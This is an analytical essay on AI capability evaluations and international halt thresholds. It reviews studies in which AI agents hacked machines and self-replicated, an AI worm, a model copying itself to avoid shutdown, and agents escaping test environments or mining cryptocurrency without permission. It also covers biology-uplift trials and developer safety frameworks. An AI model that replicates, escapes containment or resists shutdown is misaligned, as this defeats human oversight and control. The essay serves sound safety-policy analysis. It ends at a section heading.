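In May 2026, the AI safety group Palisade Research published a demonstration in which agents broke into machines and installed copies of a model there. Its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, describes this as the first demonstration to combine hacking with self-replication. Palisade set up machines with deliberate vulnerabilities and told the agents which machines to attack, but not what the vulnerabilities were. An agent had to break in, transfer a model's weights with the prompt and supporting software, and start a working copy that could attack the next machine.

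The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that success rates rose in a year from about 6 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero to 33 per cent over the same period.

Claude and GPT, however, have no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's Qwen instead of copying themselves. Qwen models did copy themselves, succeeding in between 6 and 33 per cent of attempts. In one run, a Qwen agent moved through machines in the United States, Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful move took about 50 minutes.

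Installing Qwen as a substitute is a reasonable way to test whether Claude could set up a copy, but it poorly predicts what would happen next, because the copy has only Qwen's abilities. If Opus 4.6 makes the first move and Qwen makes the next two at its best success rate, all three moves succeed in a single attempt 9 per cent of the time. If each copy were as able as Opus 4.6, the figure would be 53 per cent.

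Palisade also built a simulator to extrapolate from its results. A simulated run starting with Opus reached 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulation assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and The Decoder reports that Palisade calls the result an upper limit. A real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with processors that are powerful enough, and strong defences would stop most attempts immediately.

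Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist whom Futurism quotes from the *Guardian*, accepted that this was probably a first but compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought even moderate monitoring in a real company might make the result look much less alarming. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's working systems, which weakens part of this objection. The intrusion does not address his other objection, that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous.

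Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence similarly told Live Science that the largest models currently need too many resources to spread in this way. He also said that the agents were carrying out fairly standard intrusion steps. That is relevant to how novel the threat is, but a panel could conclude that a system can replicate even if the steps are not new.

Palisade told its agents to replicate, and its paper distinguishes whether a system can replicate from whether it would try to. The evidence on whether systems would try is disputed. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, whereas Pan and colleagues had reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that it was about to be shut down and copied itself. A halt condition based on a capability would depend only on whether a system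 can replicate.

### Smaller models and captured machines

Two later projects addressed the objection about size by using models that need less computing power. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer worm from researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. On the machines it captures, the worm runs an openly available model small enough for a single high-end processor. It detected vulnerabilities about 80 per cent of the time, exploited them about 53 per cent of the time and copied itself 88 per cent of the time.

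Clark puts the chance of a full attack at about 37 per cent, the product of the three rates. This is right if each rate counts only the attempts that reached that stage. The researchers had given the worm ready-made tools for every stage, including the copying, so the 88 per cent partly reflects their work. But the 37 per cent estimate understates what a spreading worm could do, since different copies can retry a machine after the first attempt fails.

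In October, Anthropic published its own experiments on cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens, which tend to have poor security. According to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled with the whole sequence. When Anthropic simplified the tests by removing some of the security steps, GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish. Anthropic expects small models to manage autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

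Outside experts were divided. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the technical paper interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, objected that the network was emulated and the break-in trivial. He also thought "self-replicating" was something of a misnomer, partly because Anthropic had split the model across devices. Splitting the model makes each transfer smaller, but a device that holds only a fragment cannot continue on its own.

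Chris Canal, who runs the model-evaluation company EquiStamp, took the forecast more seriously. He would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027, but told Engadget that Anthropic's staff might know more than he did. The forecast is still an extrapolation from models that could do the component tasks but could not reliably complete the whole process. The simplified tests cannot confirm it, because the steps Anthropic removed may be the ones that stop small models.

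### The parts and the whole

The table lists the strongest evidence for each part. It separates two ways of getting computing power and also includes avoiding detection, which METR's definition does not list but a system would need in order to survive.

| Part | Shown? | Environment | What the testers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Only in simplified component tests | AISI's controlled tests | A simplified version of the task |
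| Buying computing power | Only in simplified component tests | AISI's controlled tests | A simplified version of the task |
| Capturing computing power | Yes | Palisade's deliberately vulnerable machines; the Toronto prototype | Palisade: the list of targets, general software tools. Toronto: specialised tools for each stage |
| Installing a working copy | Yes | Fudan's own machines; Palisade's machines | Fudan: access to the machine, the weights and startup scripts. Palisade: Qwen's weights for Claude and GPT to install |
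| Copies making further copies | Yes | Palisade's machines in four countries | A vulnerable target for each move |
| Improving itself | No | METR's 2023 pilot, where no agent managed to improve a small model | An account with a cloud provider |
| Recovering from failed strategies | In part | Fudan's trials | A command line that reported errors |
| Staying undetected and keeping access | No | AISI's controlled tests, where models struggled to keep access | A simplified version of the task |

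No published run has combined all these parts. Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm came closest, since they took over machines, installed copies and used those copies to attack again. Neither had to earn money, improve its copies or survive a security team looking for it. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, built by researchers linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This is the closest any of these systems has come to earning money outside a test, but mining uses computing power an agent already has, and the incident does not show that the agent could have covered its own running costs.

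Some of the missing parts matter more than others. METR's definition requires a system to earn money, but a system that captures machines does not have to pay for them, so it could spread uncontrolled without any income. A panel that applied the definition literally could still be waiting for proof of income while copies were spreading on stolen machines. Fudan's definition requires too little. An agreement that used it would have required the panel to make a halt finding in December 2024 over two models that anyone could download, although each had only copied itself on a machine that the researchers had prepared.

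## Checking component scores against laboratory biology and AI research

In laboratory biology and AI research, unlike in the tests of intrusion and replication, a person usually does some of the work and may supply whatever the model lacks. Evaluators in both fields can also compare component scores with finished work, such as whether a novice made the virus or whether experts accepted a paper.

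### From a written protocol to a finished experiment

AI greatly helps non-experts plan experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol (the instructions for an experiment) for recreating a virus from scratch. The institute also found that models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Both results measure advice, which somebody still has to carry out.

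Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do the laboratory work itself. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Staff set objectives but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

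The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

If writing a protocol were the first step in a chain, and everyone who completed it was then equally likely to finish, a fivefold gain in completing that step would make finishing five times as likely. Hong and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold increase.

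The two studies set different tasks, which may explain part of the difference, but there is also reason to expect such a gain to shrink, because people who need AI to write a protocol are probably less able to carry it out. Suppose one novice in ten can write a sound protocol using the internet, and half of those can carry it out, so 5 per cent finish. AI then raises the share with a sound protocol to 50 per cent. The extra 40 per cent could not have written one themselves, and perhaps only one in fifty of them can carry it out. Completion rises from 5 to 5.8 per cent, although the component score has gone up fivefold.

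### What nine completions can show

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, as had the experts and skilled forecasters who made predictions in a companion study.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning estimate | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had reached their planning estimate by combining component scores. For the internet group, they assumed success rates of 53 per cent for growing cells, 58.5 per cent for assembling DNA and 42 per cent for producing the virus, which multiply to 13 per cent. They raised the estimate to 18.8 per cent by assuming that people who were good at growing cells would also tend to be good at producing the virus. The actual success rate for growing cells was 55.3 per cent, close to what they had assumed, but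 the other two tasks proved much harder than expected. Allowing for correlation was reasonable, but it could not correct component scores that were too high.

The trial does rule out the predictions of 27 and 40 per cent for the AI group. Four of the 77 people in that group succeeded, which is consistent with a true completion rate of roughly 2 to 13 per cent.

The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't establish that AI made no difference. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, completion would have risen from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting that. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. By the standard formula, a new trial would need about 440 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling at such low completion rates, almost six times as many as this trial had.

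The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because they added the analysis in response to the low completion rates.

A panel should not compound the estimate over several tasks either. Cubing 1.42 for the three core tasks gives 2.9, but the estimated uplift for completing the core sequence was only 1.32 in the same statistical model, with an upper limit of 2.35. One reason is that the gains were uneven, with the AI group completing the DNA task less often than the internet group.

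The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks, but the steps are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has passed the first five, so a few more people making a good start can put their group ahead at every step that follows. A separate analysis used only the furthest step each person reached in a task. It put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. This is reasonable evidence that AI helped with individual parts of the work. A future trial could use the furthest step reached as its main measure, and would then need fewer people.

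### Tacit skill and the limits of advice

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, though chance could just about explain the difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For this task, the models could give step-by-step instructions that participants could follow.

On the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, but a beginner may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a better question. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to convey in text, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube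 as more helpful than any single model.

Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, though heavier users of the models were no more successful at growing cells. In a computer-based study of novices by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, the best model alone often outperformed people using models. A human user can therefore lower a capable model's score as well as raise it. A benchmark that tests only the model may overstate what a beginner would achieve with it, while a trial with beginners may understate what a practised user would achieve.

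Even the core sequence in the laboratory trial was not an end-to-end task. Hong and colleagues supplied the DNA needed to produce the virus, so participants did not have to use what they had assembled. They also did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials. These conditions made the trial easier than a real project, but it was harder in that participants could not ask anyone for help or study between sessions.

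No published randomised laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using models released in 2026. According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute's internal studies found that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. To judge how much the AI helped, a panel would need to know how many novices succeed without it, as five people did in Hong and colleagues' trial. A panel assessing a current model would have new component scores, but its evidence on finished work would have to come from a trial of mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

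### Agents that can run experiments but not a research project

The easiest components of AI research to test are those that a computer can score, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents have already beaten human experts at some of these tasks.

Finished research is harder to grade. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the ones that are accepted.

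Kirgis and colleagues therefore chose graders who had already spent months on the same questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers would. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and processors for experiments. The two papers they produced scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

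The agents did all the engineering that the research required. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question on this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

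The agents then rejected those hypotheses based on small, weak tests. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent failed to build the detector it was supposed to design, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not rethink the research. The model might have scored well on a separate test of fault-finding, yet the agents could not use the criticism to produce a better study. However, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell how discerning the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and it might have rejected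 good ones too.

People intervened three times, fixing a fault in the supporting software that kept crashing the agents' sessions, extending the deadline by a day and asking for more readable drafts. None of this solved a research problem, but if the papers had succeeded, a panel would have had to consider whether the agents could have managed without this help.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known, as they acknowledge, for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, since the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, most of the same faults appeared. That agent spent its model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying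 out hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it chose.

### What developers report about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much research their models do. The companies measured their own work, and most of it involved people as well as models.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases.

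These figures do not show how often the agents would have succeeded alone, because OpenAI counts every intervention the same way, whether it was a brief clarification or the idea that rescued the project. If 60 out of 100 tasks succeeded and somebody intervened in 32 of those 60, the agents would have completed 28 tasks alone if every intervention was essential, and all 60 if none was.

High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. This fits Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents lack research judgement, but it may also mean that researchers prefer to make those decisions themselves.

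Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. On Anthropic's scale of automation, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction. It doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

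When agents do a larger share of the work, research doesn't speed up by the same proportion. If agents made half of a researcher's work eight times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would be only about 1.8 times faster. According to The Decoder, checking code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because people still review it.

Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the amount of research each person produces, assuming that each line of code is worth as much as before. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, the pace of progress may not have doubled, because experiments also need computing power.

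### Whether a person and a model together should count

The panel's halt condition covers only systems acting alone. That is sensible if the danger is an AI system that nobody controls, but it would be a poor rule for the dangers in this section.

In biology, the main worry is a person who could make a weapon only with a model's help. A test should therefore treat the person and the model as one system, and count a task as end-to-end if the two complete it without further help. It also needs a comparison group without AI, because the person might have succeeded without the model.

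In AI research, the worry is that AI will speed up the development of more dangerous systems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's argument about this risk for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Every day, a large developer's staff can supply the judgement that its models lack. A panel that waited for a model to do research alone might therefore reach its finding only after much of the acceleration had happened.

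Evaluators can decide what help to allow in a test by permitting whatever help the actor in the threat would have. An expert's hint halfway through a novice's laboratory task would invalidate the result, because the novice is supposed to be working without an expert. But the same hint to an agent at OpenAI would be realistic, because experts direct it.

Evaluators should also measure how much the human help contributed. They can record each intervention, then rerun the task several times from that point without it. If the success rate falls from 60 to 55 per cent, the person was mostly supervising, but if it falls to 10 per cent, the person was supplying a component the model lacks, and it would be misleading to report that the model completed the task.

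The main objection to counting shared capability is that almost any useful tool would qualify. Search engines also help novices, and programming software has sped up research for decades. A halt condition based on shared capability would have to specify how much more often people succeed with the model than without it, or how much faster they work. For novices in a laboratory, the best available estimate is too uncertain to rule out either no uplift or a doubling.

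## Procedures developers use when the evidence is partial

Developers have to decide how to handle a new model before anyone has established whether it is dangerous, and many have published rules for doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Some of the rules call only for another round of tests, while others can require the developer to stop training.

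### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company sets the alert threshold for its early-warning evaluations below the critical level so that it has time to prepare, and says it applies protections before a model reaches that level (Google DeepMind, 2025).

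Under the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind had to respond if a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready. It could pause further deployment or development, or take other measures, such as running more precise early-warning tests.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyber. Google judged that neither had reached the critical level and kept its protections in place, according to a copy of its model card on the website ConductAtlas. If every new model reaches the alert threshold, the company can no longer use it to tell which model is closest to the critical level, and it needs a harder test. The gap between the two levels also has to be wide enough for the pace of progress. In cyber, a model that completed a whole attack came only about two months after one that completed half of an attack on average, so a developer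 that tested twice a year could have seen both results for the first time in the same round.

### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

An alert threshold is useful only while testers can say that a model is still below the dangerous level. When they can't, Anthropic and OpenAI apply the safeguards for that level. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. These safeguards make the weights harder to steal and limit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI did the same in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, and in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability in cybersecurity.

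The Decoder reports that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. An internal advisory group assesses the safeguards, but management makes the final decision. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can write working exploits for undisclosed flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level.

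OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the component scores behind one such classification. OpenAI assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main things keeping novices from making a biological weapon, so it uses four written tests of that skill. It compares each score with a baseline based on experts' performance.

| Test | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
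|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on what the model knows. Scored this way, Astra beat the expert mark on three of the four tests, compared with two on the raw scores. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, though it said laboratory studies might change this conclusion. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative.

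### General abilities as leading indicators

Microsoft first tests models for general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, which it regards as precursors of dangerous ones. If a model does well enough, Microsoft tests it directly for the dangerous capabilities. As with an alert threshold, a high score requires Microsoft to investigate further, but the first tests contain nothing hazardous and are easy to repeat during training.

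OpenAI uses a similar indicator for AI research. It expects debugging to improve before research ability as a whole, so it asks models to find 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. Astra scored 78 per cent, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High capability.

A general indicator can miss a system that is dangerous in only one way. For example, the small model behind the Toronto worm would probably not score high enough on general reasoning to prompt more testing. The indicator also doesn't show which danger to expect, so a high score could justify more testing but not a finding that a specific capability warrants a halt.

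### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cyber. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find undisclosed flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

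According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this view the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, even in training and evaluation.

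Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* opened by reporting that OpenAI had assessed the model's cyber capabilities as "critical", but OpenAI had announced only that it could not rule this out.

As of 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold, and so was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the flag was a false positive. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, but this came after its agents broke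 into Hugging Face, so it was not simply a response to Astra's test results.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It began releasing the model on 3 September, at first limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

Much of the published evidence came from component tasks. In ExploitBench, the model receives a description of a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and the code that fixed it, and must write an exploit. Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. One case supported this suspicion, because Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one that it recalled from 2024. OpenAI then assembled 20 flaws disclosed more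 recently. On these, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts also ran longer tests on real software. They gave Astra an objective, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could break out of a widely used browser and run commands on the host computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a test on a hardened operating system, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control within 12 hours.

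These tasks were end-to-end tests of the first of the two conditions, which concerns finding and exploiting flaws. They tested only components of the second condition and of the panel's intrusion, which also require getting the victim to open the malicious file, moving through a network and avoiding its defenders. Whether a test covers part or all of a capability therefore depends on how the agreement defines that capability.

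Outside testing gave less support than OpenAI's own tests for the company's conclusion that Astra can attack "many" critical systems. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's browser exploit worked with the browser's sandbox, an important layer of protection, turned off. Elicitation may explain the difference, since OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular tested it without internet access. Even in OpenAI's results, one browser and one operating system are a small sample for a claim about "many" systems. OpenAI reached its conclusion by weighing all its evidence together and did not publish a score that would have settled the question.

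Between the two dates, OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations, but its posts do not date the individual tests, so outsiders cannot tell which result changed the company's mind, or whether that result was a full exploit or a component score. The safeguards also changed, and they seem to have affected OpenAI's actions more than the test results did. OpenAI restricted its work most when it was least sure of the capability, and it released the model two days after declaring the capability present. Under its rule, continued work depended on whether protections were adequate, so a firmer finding of danger did not require a longer pause.

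### Yellow and red lines

Chinese frameworks combine a warning level with a forbidden level. A *yellow line* is an early-warning indicator, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A *red line* marks an unacceptable outcome. Under Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), crossing a red line means suspending the model's development, deployment or both until the developer has adequately reduced the risk.

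The laboratory applied the scheme to 18 models available by 10 July 2025, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none had crossed a red line.

| Risk | Classification |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
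| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

In biology and chemistry, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models had crossed the warning line. This is a weaker statement than OpenAI's about Astra, because OpenAI was unsure about the dangerous level itself. A panel comparing the two statements would need to check which threshold each developer was unsure about.

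The phrase "red line" has no fixed meaning. Pan and colleagues at Fudan reported that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had surpassed the "self-replicating red line." Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab included both in its evaluation of 18 models and apparently placed them in the green zone for self-replication, since it put only some reasoning models in the yellow zone and neither of these is a reasoning model.

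Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, have since published a version for models whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets the lines lower for these models because the developer can neither monitor their use nor withdraw them. Under the framework, testers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights by fine-tuning them. A capability that would be acceptable in a model available only through the company's own interface could therefore put an open-weight model over the line.

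For a yellow-zone model, Tse and colleagues recommend restricted or staged release, perhaps to vetted researchers first. They cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which security partners tested before the company widened access and then published the weights. The developer of a red-zone model suspends its release until the model is evaluated again. If testers discover the danger after the weights are published, only other people can help, for example by fixing the software the model could attack.

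The framework has no numerical test for whether a model crosses a threshold. Developers weigh the model's capability, the likely attackers and the conditions of use against society's capacity to absorb the harm. The same model could therefore cross the threshold in a country with weak cyber defences but not in a better-defended one. A developer can work with this when deciding about one release, but states using such a threshold as a treaty trigger would first have to agree whose defences to use in the assessment.

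Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Palisade's demonstration seems to be some evidence that it does, since only the openly available Qwen models could copy themselves.

### How the classifications have held up

Of the precautionary classifications by Anthropic and OpenAI, only Astra's has a published confirmation, which came from the company that made the classification. AISI's later tests partly supported it. Astra completed the hardened range in every run it finished, but no security team was defending the network.

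OpenAI has not published a comparable confirmation for GPT-5.3-Codex. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, was the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's models were approaching High when the company first applied the label, but it is not a test of GPT-5.3-Codex.

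The biology classifications remain unconfirmed. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its newest model as High based on written tests. The best laboratory evidence, the trial by Hong and colleagues, used models from the same period as the first of these decisions and could not rule out either no uplift or a doubling. The absence of an attack since release wouldn't settle the question, because it could mean either that the model lacked the capability or that the safeguards worked.

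OpenAI may have underrated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it assessed as High, below the top level, Critical. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the model was one of two OpenAI models that used an undisclosed flaw to escape from a test environment in the Hugging Face incident. The assessment may still have been right, because Critical requires success against many hardened systems or a new strategy against hardened targets, and the other model had not been released. But a rating below Critical did not rule out serious harm.

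### Why safeguards are a weak precedent for a halt

When a company adds safeguards unnecessarily, it bears much of the burden and can reverse the decision itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity. A mistaken international halt would also harm countries and companies that were not involved in the tests, and governments would have to agree to lift it.

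A company can tolerate "cannot rule out" as a standard for safeguards because it can add protections and then release the model. The same standard may be far too easy to meet when the result is a halt. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, which makes any capability hard to rule out, and it already plans as though every new model could be High in cyber. If the same reasoning applied to a halt, it could stop training indefinitely without anyone ever showing that a model had the capability.

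Companies also keep the power to interpret and change their rules. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries, and the median score was 18 per cent and the highest 34 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and several measured their risk against what competitors were doing. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation under the law. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies had shown they could not be trusted to police themselves.

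Competition has already weakened some developers' commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic scaled back its pledge to pause training, arguing that a developer that stopped alone might leave the field to less careful ones. An international halt would remove that objection because it would bind rivals too, so the companies' reluctance to stop alone is poor evidence of what they would accept if everyone had to stop.

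## Deciding whether partial demonstrations suffice for an international halt

A worldwide halt costs more than a company's safeguards and is harder to reverse. To decide whether component results justify one, the panel has to compare the harm from an unnecessary halt with the harm from failing to halt when the danger is real.

### The probability that justifies a halt

Let p be the probability that the model has the full capability, given everything the panel knows. If the panel calls a halt and the capability is absent, the world pays a cost C for nothing. If the capability is present, the halt avoids a loss L, counted after subtracting what the halt itself costs. On average, a halt is worth calling when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

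p > C/(C + L).

If L is 20 times C, the bar is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If L is only 3 times C, the bar is 25 per cent.

The rule comes from medicine. As *The threshold model revisited* explains, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when the diagnosis is not very probable, because malaria can kill quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy, because it is so toxic. People who disagree about halting AI training often disagree about which of these cases a halt resembles.

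L includes only the harm this halt would prevent, so it is smaller than the total harm the capability could do. If anyone can already download the model, stopping the training of its successors leaves it in circulation, so L may be small even though the danger is great. L also has to allow for the chance that nobody uses the capability or that defences hold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, since the harm also depends on who attacks and what they attack. C includes the benefits the world would forgo, including the defensive tools the next models would have provided.

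### A worked example

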